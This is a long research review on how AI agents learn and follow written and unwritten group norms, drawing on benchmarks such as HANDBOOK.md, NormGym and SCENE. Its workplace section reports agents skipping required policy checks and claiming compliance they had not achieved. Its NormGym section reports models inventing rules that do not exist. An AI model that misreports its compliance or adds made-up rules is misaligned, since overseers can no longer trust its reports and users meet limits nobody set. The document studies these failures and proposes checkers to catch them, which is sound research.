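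An agent that reads only AGENTS.md could miss a project's rules on AI contributions. Open Source Says No, a catalog of such rules, traces the bans at the photo manager Immich and the search engine Meilisearch to each project's general guide for contributors. The bans also differ in scope. Immich asks people not to submit code changes generated with a language model, while the code library stb also refuses bug reports that an AI has reviewed. Projects that allow AI often attach conditions. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026) reports that 51% of 118 policies required contributors to disclose AI help and 74% required a human to take part.

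A community's written rules can change quickly. In June 2026 the Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) announced new rules for Godot, a program for making games, because reviewers could not keep up with the number of contributions and found it demoralizing to give feedback to a machine. Zorz (2026) reported in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the subreddit's moderators barred AI projects in October. A model whose training text ends in June 2026 cannot have learned the October rule, and a system that relies on a copy of the subreddit's rules saved in September will miss it too.

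To avoid applying outdated rules, a system can fetch them again for each decision and record which version it used. This takes little effort, but no study cited here measures how much it improves accuracy. Research on past decisions instead needs the rules that were in force at the time. Kachwala and colleagues had to match moderators' comments from before March 2023 to rules from November 2025, and they acknowledge that some matches may be anachronistic.

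An agent may not follow a project's instructions even when it has the right file in its current version. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared projects' instructions with the code changes that agents then made. Agents complied more often than not, but the instructions were split between those they followed consistently and those they never followed. A project may not notice when an agent ignores an instruction because, as *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out, nothing in the file confirms that the agent obeyed it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* turned most of the observable instructions into scripts that check for compliance, and a project could run similar scripts before accepting a change.

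### When a model's own judgment prevails

A model may also have the right rule in its prompt and still decide by its general sense of what is acceptable. In a December 2020 discussion about a hotel, a member of r/santamonica told another user, "You must work for Dell," and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The correct answer in Kachwala and colleagues' benchmark is Rule 6, which forbids calling people paid shills because they disagree. GPT-5.2 chose Rule 2, on respecting other users, and explained that the insult felt like a personal attack. But Rule 2 protects users of the forum, and the insult was about Dell, who wasn't taking part.

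Removing the comment would still have been right, so the mistake would only have affected the reason given to the user. In r/RoastMe, a model with the same habit would remove comments that the community wants. Kachwala and colleagues suggest that models learn universal standards in training and apply them everywhere. The high accuracy on civility rules fits this explanation, but across all types of rules, accuracy was only weakly related to how many communities had that type of rule.

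In workplaces, agents can also follow a user's request instead of the written policy. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tested agents in 65 simulated companies with handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. The best agent completed 36.2% of trials under strict grading, and most leading systems completed fewer than 25%. Agents put an immediate request ahead of the policy, skipped required checks, forgot details during long tasks, or claimed to have complied when they hadn't.

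Sometimes the agent lacks a fact that the policy depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that finds three files, including a handbook for new employees, and shares them all. Whether that is allowed can depend on which documents are restricted, and the assistant may be unable to see that. Reading the policy more carefully would not help, so the company has to give the assistant access to that information or check the action separately.

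A second check can help when an agent has a policy but doesn't follow it. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a separate model read the whole conversation before each action that would change something, such as a booking. The checker compares the action with the company's policy and either allows it or blocks it and names the missing step.

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, convert a written policy into a map of the required steps, which a checker uses to guide the agent through the conversation. They tested it on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, and measured how often an agent completed the same task in all four attempts. The average score of an agent running on GPT-5.4 rose from .42 to .62. The largest gain, from .19 to .61, was in telecom, where the procedures are the most structured. A rule such as "no low-effort posts" has no steps to map, so the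 method would probably help a subreddit much less.

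## Inferring unwritten norms from behavior and sanctions

When a group has no written rule and keeps no record of its decisions, a newcomer can learn its norms only from what people do and how others react. The newcomer may be sanctioned for something it did, as the software team's assistant was when nobody answered its list of mistakes. It may see someone else sanctioned. It may also see people do things without being sanctioned, which suggests that the group allows them. Unsanctioned acts are usually far more common than sanctions, and a learner that ignores them may have little other evidence. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020) notes that learning from violations is difficult, if not impossible, where members mostly comply.

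People readily combine evidence from behavior and sanctions. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked 200 Americans about a restaurant with a station for returning trays. One diner leaves her tray on the table, and another may or may not ask her to return it. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely to exist if the first diner left hers, but their estimate rose again if the second diner asked her to return it. A story about littering produced the same pattern. Participants also allowed for personal wishes, since someone may return a tray because she likes tidy tables. Models in which both norms and wishes influence behavior predicted participants' answers well (correlations of .83 to .98), while models with norms alone did much worse (.38 and .46).

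### Bayes' rule for candidate norms

Bayes' rule states how much an observation should change a learner's belief in one hypothesis compared with another. For two candidate norms, A and B, it can be written with odds:

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the observation if A holds ÷ probability of the observation if B holds)

*A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) uses this form to compare each candidate norm with the possibility that there are no norms. The method allows for violations that nobody notices or punishes, and for people who punish acts that break no norm.

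Suppose a new programmer joins the software team and wonders whether it has a norm against criticizing colleagues in the open channel. Assume that team members sanction violations 90% of the time. They also sanction permitted acts 2% of the time, perhaps because someone is in a bad mood. She then sees a colleague criticize someone's code in the channel, and nobody objects. The chance of that is 10% if the norm exists and 98% if it doesn't, so the odds that the norm exists fall to about a tenth of what they were. After three unsanctioned criticisms, the odds are about a thousandth of what they were at the start. If she started at even odds, she should now put them at about 940 to 1 against the norm.

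A sanction has a larger effect in the other direction, because it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.02, or 45. Two sanctions would outweigh the three unpunished acts and leave the norm about twice as likely as its rival. An act that both hypotheses permit, such as praising a colleague, multiplies the odds by 1, so she learns nothing from it about whether criticism is allowed, however often she sees it.

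These numbers depend heavily on how reliably the group enforces its norms. If only one violation in ten draws a sanction, an unpunished act multiplies the odds by 0.92, and she would need to see about 80 of them to reach a thousandth. Silent sanctions also carry less information than open ones. Suppose half of ordinary messages in the channel get no reply, compared with 90% of offending ones. Silence then multiplies the odds by only 1.8, so the team's assistant would need six or seven unanswered messages to learn as much as from one open reprimand. The multiplication also assumes the observations are independent. Three unpunished criticisms from the team's manager should count for less than three from different people, because colleagues may be reluctant to sanction a manager for anything.

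People's choices are also evidence of a norm, even if nobody reacts to them. Cranefield and colleagues calculate a separate ratio for this evidence. Suppose two routes to a destination are equally good, a candidate norm forbids one of them, and 99% of people comply with norms. Without the norm, half of the travelers would take each route. With it, 99.5% would take the permitted one (the 99% who comply and half of the rest). Each traveler who takes that route therefore nearly doubles the odds that the norm exists, and ten in a row raise them almost a thousandfold. This works only if the learner knows that the other route was open and that people had no other reason to avoid it.

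In a simulation by Cranefield and colleagues, a Bayesian learner observed agents moving through a network of 35 points under hidden norms, with a violation rate of 1%. After 20 observations, the learner accepted about 96% of the journeys that the norms allowed, and about 65% of the journeys it accepted were actually allowed. An older method based on sanctions accepted 5% of the allowed journeys, and another, which assumes that nearly everyone complies, accepted none. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the hidden norms were all of a form it was built to express.

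### Learning norms from a list

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, applied the same reasoning to a richer simulated world. Its agents gathered apples, which grew back more slowly as a nearby river got dirty. Three experienced agents followed five norms, including one that required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river whenever it was more than 30% polluted. A newcomer began with 68 candidate norms and assigned each a low probability. It assumed that the others shared a set of norms and otherwise pursued their own interests, so when an agent passed up an easy apple, the newcomer had reason to suspect a prohibition. The experiments contained no sanctions.

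The newcomer became confident of most of the five norms within 300 steps, whereas learners without such a model of other agents need millions, according to Oldenburg and Tan. Much of the difference comes from the designers supplying the list of candidate norms and an accurate account of how the other agents plan. One norm, which obliged farmers to pay the cleaner in apples, reached an average probability of only 0.4. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay, and the newcomer often took a failure to pay as a sign that they had no such duty.

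The newcomer also accepted far too many norms. By the end it had found 83% of the real ones, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four out of 13. Some of the extra norms came from coincidences. Because the cleaners did their job, the newcomer never saw anyone walking about while the river was more than 55% polluted, so it concluded that this was forbidden. Others overlapped with real norms, since an agent that cleans the river at 30% pollution also satisfies a rule about cleaning it at 40%. A full Bayesian calculation would account for one of these rules making the other unnecessary, but it would have to compare every possible combination of 68 norms, about 300 billion billion of them, so Oldenburg and Tan updated the probability of each norm separately.

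A language model in a new workplace has no list of candidate norms, so it has to come up with them itself. Evidence cannot raise the probability of a norm the model never considers. Oldenburg and Tan suggest that a language model's general knowledge could supply the candidates and their starting probabilities. This seems promising for norms that resemble ones in the model's training text, but less so for a rule that arose from a quarrel within one team.

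### Learning in group chats

Two tests from 2026 put language models into group chats with hidden norms, much like the software team's channel. In *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), other language models played the rest of the group. They followed a norm, such as answering bad exam results with dark jokes instead of sympathy, and sanctioned the tested model when it broke the norm. Six models each went through 1,000 short conversations.

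The tested models usually detected open criticism. When sanctioned, Claude Opus 4.7 apologized, retracted or changed its manner within three turns in 84% of cases, and the weakest model, Mistral Medium 3.1, did so in 58%. Across models, the rate was 80% after a direct reprimand and 61% after mockery. A model must detect a sanction to work out which norm it broke, but an apology doesn't prove that it has identified the norm.

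Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether models learned from other group members' example. For Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the more often others had demonstrated the norm before the model's first violation, the less often the model broke the norm again (correlations of −.33 and −.24). The correlation was close to zero for the other four models. The models' existing habits also interfered with compliance, which was 99% when the group used informal address but only 64% when it used formal address.

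*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) includes no sanctions. A model reads a conversation of 20 to 34 messages, two or three of which show members following the norm, and then writes the next message. In one group, for instance, members answer yes-or-no questions with only "yes" or "no". The researchers discarded conversations in which an assistant's ordinary reply would have followed the norm anyway, which left 38.

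With no special instructions, Claude Fable 5 followed the norm in 47.4% of the conversations, and the other seven models in 21% to 37%. The researchers then added a few lines to the prompt, including the hint that there "may be a repeated local pattern or norm" in the conversation. Claude Fable 5 rose to 81.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 36.8% to 84.2%. These figures are rough because there were only 38 conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, but the gains are too large for either problem to explain easily. The two models could evidently infer most of the norms but did not try to until the prompt suggested it. In Bayesian terms, they seem to start with too low a probability that a group has any norm of its own. Some other models did not benefit from the hint, such as GPT-5.5, which gained less than three points, and Mistral Medium 3.1, which lost more than ten.

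### A test with arbitrary norms

A model that gives one-word answers in a chat was probably trained on text from terse groups, so it may be recognizing a familiar style rather than learning a new norm. Researchers can prevent this by testing models on arbitrary norms, called "silly rules" in the literature, which are enforced but serve no evident material purpose. Real groups have many of these, such as rules about headwear, and punish violations as seriously as they do for useful rules. An estimate of norms fixed during training doesn't help a model with such rules. However, many real norms do make sense, and a newcomer who can guess their purpose will learn them faster than such a test suggests.

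*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests normative competence on 50 arbitrary norms. A newcomer enters a small simulated room, seen from above as a grid, with five to nine other agents whose shirts show which of three social groups they belong to. At each step, the newcomer moves one cell or waits. It has to complete two goals, such as taking a seat in a café and then leaving. The newcomer can break the norm, but any agent that does so gets a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step. The newcomer also loses 20 points for breaking it, as many as it earns for completing both goals.

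The norms fall into four families:

- Access norms (12) limit where agents may go. In one, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms (11) govern how or when an agent may act, for example by allowing movement only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms (16) set the shape of the queue at a counter, which may have to zigzag or bend to the left.
- Allocation norms (11) share out space. One reserves a different seating area for each shirt color.

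The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. It is prompted to infer the group's norm, and after every step it writes down its best guess and its confidence. At any given time, all but one of the other agents know the norm and follow it. The remaining agent takes the shortest path regardless of the norm, so the newcomer can also see others being sanctioned.

The newcomer is then tested in separate episodes, where it can no longer revise its guess. Each norm has three test episodes in the café and three in a room the newcomer hasn't seen, such as a bank or a library. Each episode lasts up to 100 steps. The most direct route to the goals always breaks the norm, so an agent cannot comply by luck. The main measure, joint success, is the percentage of episodes in which the newcomer completes both goals without violating the norm.

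### Results

This table gives joint success in the café by family, with the overall figures for both settings below.

| Norms | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human performances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 36.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 37.5 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
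| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 15.2 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All, in the café | 55.3 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |
| All, in unseen rooms | 51.3 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 88.7 | 88.0 |

Four smaller models with open weights scored between 0.0% and 3.3% in the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's joint success rose from 44.0% to 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm. It could therefore follow nearly all of the norms, and most of its failures came from not having learned them. Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals, so it too had little trouble with the tasks themselves. What the models learned mostly carried over to new rooms.

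For the human figure, Li and colleagues report the best attempt at each norm, not the average. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random set of 25, which makes about four attempts per norm. If every attempt had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. Typical participants may therefore have done no better than Claude Opus 5. The figure does show that people can solve most of the norms, which is what the researchers wanted to check.

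Joint success can also miss a mistake that the café test shares with the apple world. Models often believed in norms that didn't exist. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% were invented additions, and another 29% merely repeated its instructions. In one case it described a left-bending queue correctly, then added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. An agent can obey such imaginary rules and still count as fully successful, provided they don't stop it from finishing. (Li and colleagues also tested whether a harmless habit shared by all the other agents would mislead GPT-5.6 Sol, which bears on the separate problem of telling norms from habits.)

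Simpler programs learned very little from penalties alone. The researchers trained these programs by trial and error, one for each norm, for a million steps each. Without penalties, the programs completed almost all of their goals in the café but rarely complied with the norm as well. With penalties, they chose to wait on about 55% of steps because they had learned that standing still seldom breaks a norm. They completed only 11% to 16% of their goals. The rate of completing a goal while also complying with the norm was 8.0% for one type of program and 12.7% for the other.

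### A false belief and 173 counterexamples

Li and colleagues had a language model grade how closely each guess matched the real norm. Guesses improved most just after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. They improved quickly for about 50 steps and then largely stopped, although the models kept breaking the norm. Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

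In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that agents must not move within six cells of someone from another social group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 moves that this rule would forbid, and none drew a sanction. The model revised the rule only at step 96, when it was sanctioned itself.

By the reasoning in the programmer's case, three unpunished moves should have cut the odds of this belief to about a thousandth of their earlier value, and the other agents made about three such moves at every step. Sanctions in NormGym are also more reliable than in that example, because every violation gets a red cross and no permitted move does. A learner that knew this could have dropped the belief after a single counterexample. The prompt did not say that every violation gets a cross, so the model had some reason not to drop the belief that quickly. But even if it had assumed that the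 group punishes only one violation in ten, 173 unpunished moves would have made the belief about 2.5 million times less likely relative to a rival that permits them. The moves were not fully independent, since the same few agents made them, but that hardly makes the belief plausible.

The averages are weaker evidence of a failure than this case. Most compliant behavior, like the praise in the team's channel, fits many candidate norms, so even a perfect learner would often have no reason to change its guess after seeing it. But a sanction on the newcomer shows directly that its guess was wrong or incomplete, because the newcomer was presumably trying to comply.

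The design of the test also favored learning from one's own sanctions. The model received a written notice in its prompt when it was sanctioned, and the record of its last ten steps marked its sanctions, along with up to five older ones. Sanctions on others appeared only as a red cross in the current image, so the model could recall them later only if it had mentioned them in its written reasoning. It also had to compare positions and shirt colors to see that a neighbor's move contradicted its belief. Part of the difference may therefore come from what the models could easily see and remember, not from how they weigh evidence. A fairer comparison would record everyone's sanctions in the same way.

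### Whether training helps

Li and colleagues then tried to teach normative competence to Qwen3-VL-4B, a much smaller model. They trained it on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17, handling each family separately. They compared four exercises. In norm selection, the model reads a history of events and picks the real norm from a list. In compliant action, it chooses a permitted move that also makes progress toward its goal. In norm judgment, it decides whether another agent's move breaks the norm. The fourth combines compliant action and norm judgment.

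| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise before training | Accuracy after training | Joint success in the full test | Goals completed in the full test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Norm selection | 16.6 | 47.0 | 3.9 | 33.3 |
| Compliant action | 26.0 | 55.7 | 2.0 | 43.1 |
| Norm judgment | 53.4 | 79.9 | 0.0 | 23.5 |
| Action and judgment | 39.7 | 70.2 | 13.7 | 44.1 |

The model improved at every exercise, but little of this carried over to the full test. In the best result, joint success rose from 0.0% to 13.7% (seven of 51 episodes). Training on norm judgment alone taught the model to judge other agents' moves when asked, but did not change its own conduct. Claude Fable 5 improved in the chat test after a short hint, which suggests a similar gap between what a model can infer and what it infers unprompted.

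The gain is also not evidence that the model learned to make better use of other agents' behavior. When Li and colleagues tracked the model's guesses during the learning phase, the guesses still hardly changed after it saw others comply or be sanctioned.

The improvement could have other causes. The model also became better at completing its goals, which joint success requires. This can't be the whole explanation, since training on compliant action alone raised goal completion almost as much but raised joint success by only 2 points. Training within a family may also have taught the model what sort of norm to expect. After practice on eight access norms, its guesses could favor doors and seating areas before it had observed anyone's movements. That would give it a better Bayesian prior without improving its use of evidence. Finally, every exercise that helped began with extra training on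 examples of successful play, which training on norm judgment alone did not include. Li and colleagues report no score for training on those examples alone, so their share of the gain is unknown.

### How far the results carry over

NormGym is simpler than real groups in several ways. Each community has one norm, which stays the same while the newcomer learns. The other agents follow scripts, and everyone sees each sanction immediately. The software team's assistant had none of these advantages, and it had to work out which of its many messages had caused the silence. Real settings are easier in some respects. The assistant could have asked a colleague, and it could have guessed that people dislike public criticism, whereas nobody could guess that a café allows movement only on even-numbered turns. So a score of 55.3% does not estimate how often a model would learn the norms of an office.

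The scores may also become outdated quickly. The study appeared in November 2026 but tested models available that September, and as of early December there seem to be no results for newer ones. Models released close together can score very differently on such tasks. When Winiarek and colleagues hinted at a norm in their chat test, Claude Opus 4.8 followed it in 47.4% of conversations and Claude Fable 5 in 81.6%.

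## Telling an enforced norm from a common habit

A behavior can be common without being required, and only people's reactions when someone omits it show whether it is a norm or a habit. Suppose all eight guests at a dinner clink glasses before they drink, and all eight drink red wine. A ninth guest can see that both behaviors are common, but not which of them the others expect from him. He could find out by omitting each one. If he asks for white wine, probably nobody will react, but if he drinks before clinking glasses, somebody may frown.

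Seeing someone skip clinking glasses is far more informative than seeing more people clink, whether or not the omission draws a frown. People would probably clink whether it was an enforced norm or just a common habit.

Wynn and colleagues state the test as a counterfactual question: would the group have sanctioned the same response if it had lacked behavior X but was otherwise unchanged? If a guest orders white wine and also skips the toast, he can't tell from a frown which of the two caused it.

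### A debate with a hidden norm

The experiment places a newcomer in a community of language models that debate hard multiple-choice questions. Over three rounds, each model writes an answer with its reasoning, reads what the others wrote and revises its answer. Two established members, both running OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, know a hidden norm and always follow it. The newcomer is Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google that gets more questions right when it can read the members' reasoning. The members share their reasoning only if the newcomer's last message followed the norm. Otherwise they reply "No response."

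The newcomer goes through 50 questions under each norm. At first it mostly watches the members talk to each other, and by the last question it takes part in every round.

The 48 norms are deliberately arbitrary. Ten use made-up words, such as opening every message with "gramblix" or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". The other 38 adapt instructions from an existing benchmark, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or using the word "true" exactly twice. A few require behavior that is already common in chatbots. Compliance was highest, at 66%, for writing at least three paragraphs, and some of that compliance probably involved no learning.

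In the simplest version, the newcomer's prompt contained a record of its last ten debates, including the refusals. The newcomer rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using Claude Sonnet, a far more capable model, did not solve the problem. Wynn and colleagues conclude that memory alone is not enough. But the prompt never mentioned a norm, and its only guidance was to find constructive ways to resume the dialogue if others avoided discussion. Some models in Winiarek and colleagues' chat test improved greatly after a hint that a norm might exist, so the lack of a hint may explain part of the newcomer's failure.

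### Four modules for inferring the norm

The researchers then added a normative module, a separate model that edits the newcomer's draft before the members see it. They tried four designs.

| Module | What it reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edit | Members' conversations | Rewrites the draft to match them, without stating a rule |
| Infer then edit | Members' conversations | States the rule in a sentence or two, then edits the draft to satisfy it |
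| Theory of mind | Members' messages and the newcomer's | Estimates what each member believes the norm is and how strongly that member enforces it, combines the estimates into a rule, then edits |
| Contrastive | Members' messages and the newcomer's refused ones | Looks for what separates the two sets, states it as a rule, then edits |

Modules raised compliance considerably, but the size of the increase depended on the model inside them. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, compared with 36% for Qwen3 8B and 35% for GPT-5 nano. Direct editing was the most reliable design, at 61%. Compliance with the infer-then-edit module ranged from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B, probably because a wrong description spoils every edit that relies on it.

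Newcomers complied 61% of the time with norms that required one small insertion, such as a symbol, but only 17% of the time with norms that required an exact count. Low compliance doesn't always mean that the module failed to infer the norm, since a model can correctly infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount. The prompts may also cause some failures. The contrastive module's editing prompt requires plain text without special characters, which conflicts with any norm that requires an emoji. With Qwen3 8B, this module followed a norm requiring a star symbol 79% of the time and one requiring a star emoji 0% of the time.

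### Copying the quirks

Wynn and colleagues tested whether newcomers can tell the norm from habits by giving individual members quirks that nobody enforced. In one community, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt emoji, but members' messages also contained stars, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". The researchers counted how often the newcomer copied any quirk.

The combinations of module and model that followed the norm most often also copied quirks most often. Many copied quirks more often than they followed the norm, but this comparison is a little unfair because there is one norm and several quirks. A newcomer that independently copies each of three quirks 40% of the time will copy at least one of them 78% of the time. A newcomer may also write "side" without copying anyone.

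The modules' written rules are better evidence of confusion. In the lightning-bolt community, a theory-of-mind module's rule required every response to contain the lightning bolt, the star, "side" and "velmish". The rule also included made-up purposes, with lightning bolts marking paragraphs and stars marking secondary points in lists. In another community, where the norm was to include a star, a contrastive module's rule required "velmish" and left out the star.

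Some of the copying results from how the modules work. The direct-edit module is prompted to write a message consistent with the patterns in the transcripts, so adding a star follows its instructions. The infer-then-edit module is given no refused messages. The contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which do receive them, copied somewhat less relative to how well they followed the norm. But a newcomer's early messages tend to lack both the lightning bolt and all three quirks, so a refusal doesn't show which omission caused it. Once the newcomer uses all four, the members answer, and it gets no evidence that the quirks are unnecessary.

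The members' own messages should help distinguish a norm from a habit. If only one member uses stars, the other gets answers without using them, and a single such message is enough to rule out a norm of using stars. The theory-of-mind module is instructed to check that every member's message satisfies its rule. However, it receives the members' messages pooled and without names, which makes one member's habit harder to recognize.

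A newcomer may also copy the star as a sensible precaution. Including it takes almost no effort, while omitting a required star would make the newcomer lose a round of the members' reasoning, so copying makes sense even if the star is probably irrelevant. Caution can't justify a written rule that the star is mandatory, but it makes the rate of copying hard to interpret.

Wynn and colleagues therefore set up the test so that copying the members would leave the newcomer less room to answer. They limited the newcomer's responses to 200 words, told both the newcomer and its module about the limit, and gave the members long-winded quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or splitting the reasoning into at least twelve numbered steps. A newcomer that copies the sonnet uses up about half its words before it gets to the question.

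With nearly every combination of module and model, both accuracy and compliance with the norm fell steeply. For Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the modules, both fell by over 50% with every module. The researchers take this as evidence that the models imitate indiscriminately, since a selective newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. This is plausible, but the experiment introduced the long quirks and the word limit together. A lightning bolt may be harder to notice in a transcript full of sonnets and timelines, even for a newcomer that copies none of them. Comparing the same long quirks with and without the limit would separate the two explanations.

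### What children copy

Psychologists have studied similar behavior in children for two decades. Over-imitation means copying behaviors that others show but no norm requires. In developmental research, the copied behavior is usually a step that plainly does nothing for the task. *Do children imitate even when it is costly?* (Zhao, Fong and colleagues, 2023) describes the classic experiment, in which an adult poked a stick into two openings of a box, although the reward was behind only one. When the box was transparent, chimpanzees skipped the useless opening, but children still copied both steps. Adults over-imitate too, and researchers have found the behavior in several cultures, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*.

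Children often seem to copy the useless step because they take it for a norm. *The rationality of (over)imitation* (Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) describes experiments in which a puppet takes a turn after the child. When the puppet leaves out the useless step, children frequently criticize it unprompted, as people do when someone breaks a norm but not when someone departs from a habit.

Children are much less likely to copy an action when only one person does it than when everyone does. Evans, Laland and colleagues (2017), in *Selective copying of the majority suggests children are broadly "optimal-" rather than "over-" imitators*, showed four- to six-year-olds a video of four adults getting a sticker out of a puzzle box. Some of the adults first slid a door open and shut twice, which achieved nothing. When all four adults did this, 86% of children copied it on their first try. When one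 adult skipped the extra step, the rate fell by about half, to 41%. When only one adult slid the door, 14% of children copied it, about the same as the 16% who slid the door without having seen any video.

These children would apparently have ignored a quirk that belonged to one member of a community. But they had an advantage over the newcomer in the debate, because a child can see that sliding the door does nothing to release the sticker. The required lightning bolt and the star are equally useless for answering a question, so the newcomer can only tell them apart by what the members enforce.

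Wynn and colleagues also contrast their word-limit result with a 2016 experiment by Keupp and others, in which preschoolers copied unnecessary actions less when doing so had a downside. Zhao and colleagues point out that the downside in that experiment was damage to somebody else's belongings, and that other studies of copying with a downside have had mixed results. In some, children kept copying even though it put them at a disadvantage.

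Their own experiment gave children a strong reason to stop copying. An adult built a small tower from marshmallows and craft sticks, then took only the marshmallow on top. A child who copied this exactly would get one of five possible marshmallows. Children who heard that the adult was building a tower tended to finish the tower, even though this meant getting fewer marshmallows. Those who heard that the adult was collecting marshmallows still stacked the materials first, but then found their own ways to collect more.

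Children are therefore less reliably selective than the contrast with language models suggests, though what they gave up depended on what they thought the task was for. The second group performed a useless ritual and still got more of what it wanted, while the models under the word limit did worse on both the norm and the questions.

### Why GPT-5.6 Sol did better with habits

Li and colleagues report a more encouraging result from NormGym, their simulated rooms with arbitrary norms. They took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had fully succeeded and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never led to a sanction. If the norm governed how or when agents move, the other agents also all left by the same door. If it governed access to places or the sharing of space, they also alternated between moving one step and waiting one step.

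GPT-5.6 Sol still had full success on six of the eight norms, and it never identified the habit as the norm. The other two norms forbid leaving by a particular door. In one of these cases, the model wrongly inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the other agents' habitual pauses, and it missed the forbidden door.

The studies differ partly in what they count as a mistake. In the debate, a newcomer that includes both the lightning bolt and the star has over-imitated. In NormGym, a newcomer could pause after every step and still get full success, so the result on six norms doesn't show that the model copied nothing. The stronger evidence is that the model never named the habit as the norm when it stated its beliefs.

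GPT-5.6 Sol is also far more capable than the newcomer in the debate and the small models in its modules. But greater capability doesn't seem to stop models from adding rules. In the debate, the combinations that were better at following the norm copied more quirks. In NormGym, even the top scorer, Claude Opus 5, invented many rules, while weaker models often stated a single rule or none. A frontier model might still copy fewer quirks in the debate, and running GPT-5.6 Sol there would test this.

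The type of norm probably matters more. In the debate, the researchers drew the ordinary quirks from the same list as the norms, so only enforcement distinguishes a required lightning bolt from an optional star. In NormGym, the habit and the norm involved different things, such as the timing of steps when the norm was about doors. Copying the habit is also less tempting there, because pausing after every step nearly doubles the length of a trip and the newcomer loses a fraction of a point for each step. Results may have been worse for the two door norms because agents comply with them just by using another door, which is hard to notice, while their pauses are visible at every other step.

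The most important difference may be how clearly the newcomer can see what draws a sanction. A refusal in the debate applies to a whole message, which may lack several things at once, while NormGym's red cross applies to a single move. Whenever the newcomer in NormGym takes two steps in a row and gets no cross, it has evidence that the group doesn't require waiting, so it repeatedly runs the counterfactual test on the habit just by walking to its goal. The newcomer in the debate never gets this kind of evidence about the star if it leaves out the star only in messages that also lack the lightning bolt.

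Finally, Li and colleagues chose norms that the model had already mastered. A habit is most likely to mislead a learner that is still unsure of the norm, and the test left out those cases. The selection also makes the two failures harder to interpret, because a perfect score can be partly luck and the model might have done worse on some norms the second time even without an added habit. For both reasons, results from eight norms and one model are weak evidence that language models can generally tell norms from habits.

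A newcomer can test the norm itself instead of waiting for informative evidence. Once the members in the debate have answered a message containing all four items, it could leave out the star in the next one. If they still answer, the star isn't required. Because the members enforce the norm every time, testing all four items this way would take four messages, only one of which would be refused. None of the modules' prompts suggests such an experiment, and Wynn and colleagues leave it to future work to let newcomers decide when to watch and when to take part.

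Experiments are riskier in a real group. If the software team's assistant skipped a habit that turned out to be an enforced norm, it might face another week of silence. It would do better to look for a colleague who had skipped the habit without trouble, or to ask someone.

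## Remembering learned norms and revising them when they change

Suppose a colleague tells the software team's assistant that criticism belongs in private messages. The assistant can follow the norm for the rest of that conversation, but in-context learning doesn't carry over, so the next conversation starts with the same frozen estimate. The assistant can also lose the explanation within one very long conversation, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

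An external memory stores what the assistant has learned as text. After a conversation, the assistant writes a note such as "this team sends criticism privately", and a program saves it. Before a later conversation, the program searches the notes and adds the relevant ones to the prompt. *EvoMemBench* (2026) describes this as a loop in which an agent acts on the current conversation and its memory, receives feedback, and updates the memory based on its observations, its actions and their results. This is a form of retrieval from documents the assistant wrote itself, so it can look up norms that nobody else has written down.

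### Learning etiquette over repeated conversations

Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, tested such memories at the University of Cambridge and the Technion. They built 1,264 scenarios set in China, France, Japan, New Zealand and Saudi Arabia. In each scenario, a learner model tries to get something from another character, for example at a formal business dinner. The character must not explain the relevant cultural norms, and grants the request only if the learner observes them.

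The learners were six small open models with roughly two to eight billion weights. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, played the other character and then judged the learner against a checklist of norms. It gave a reputation score of 1 for following every norm, 0 for following only some, and −1 for violating any.

The researchers compared two kinds of memory. With turn-level memory, the learner infers the other character's beliefs, desires and intentions at every turn, and stores the beliefs and desires. With session-level memory, it reads the transcript and the change in its reputation after the conversation ends, then writes down general norms. Each learner went through 50 scenarios per culture three times. The table gives average reputation scores. For the two kinds of memory, these averages cover the second and third rounds.

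| Learner | No memory | Turn-level memory | Session-level memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
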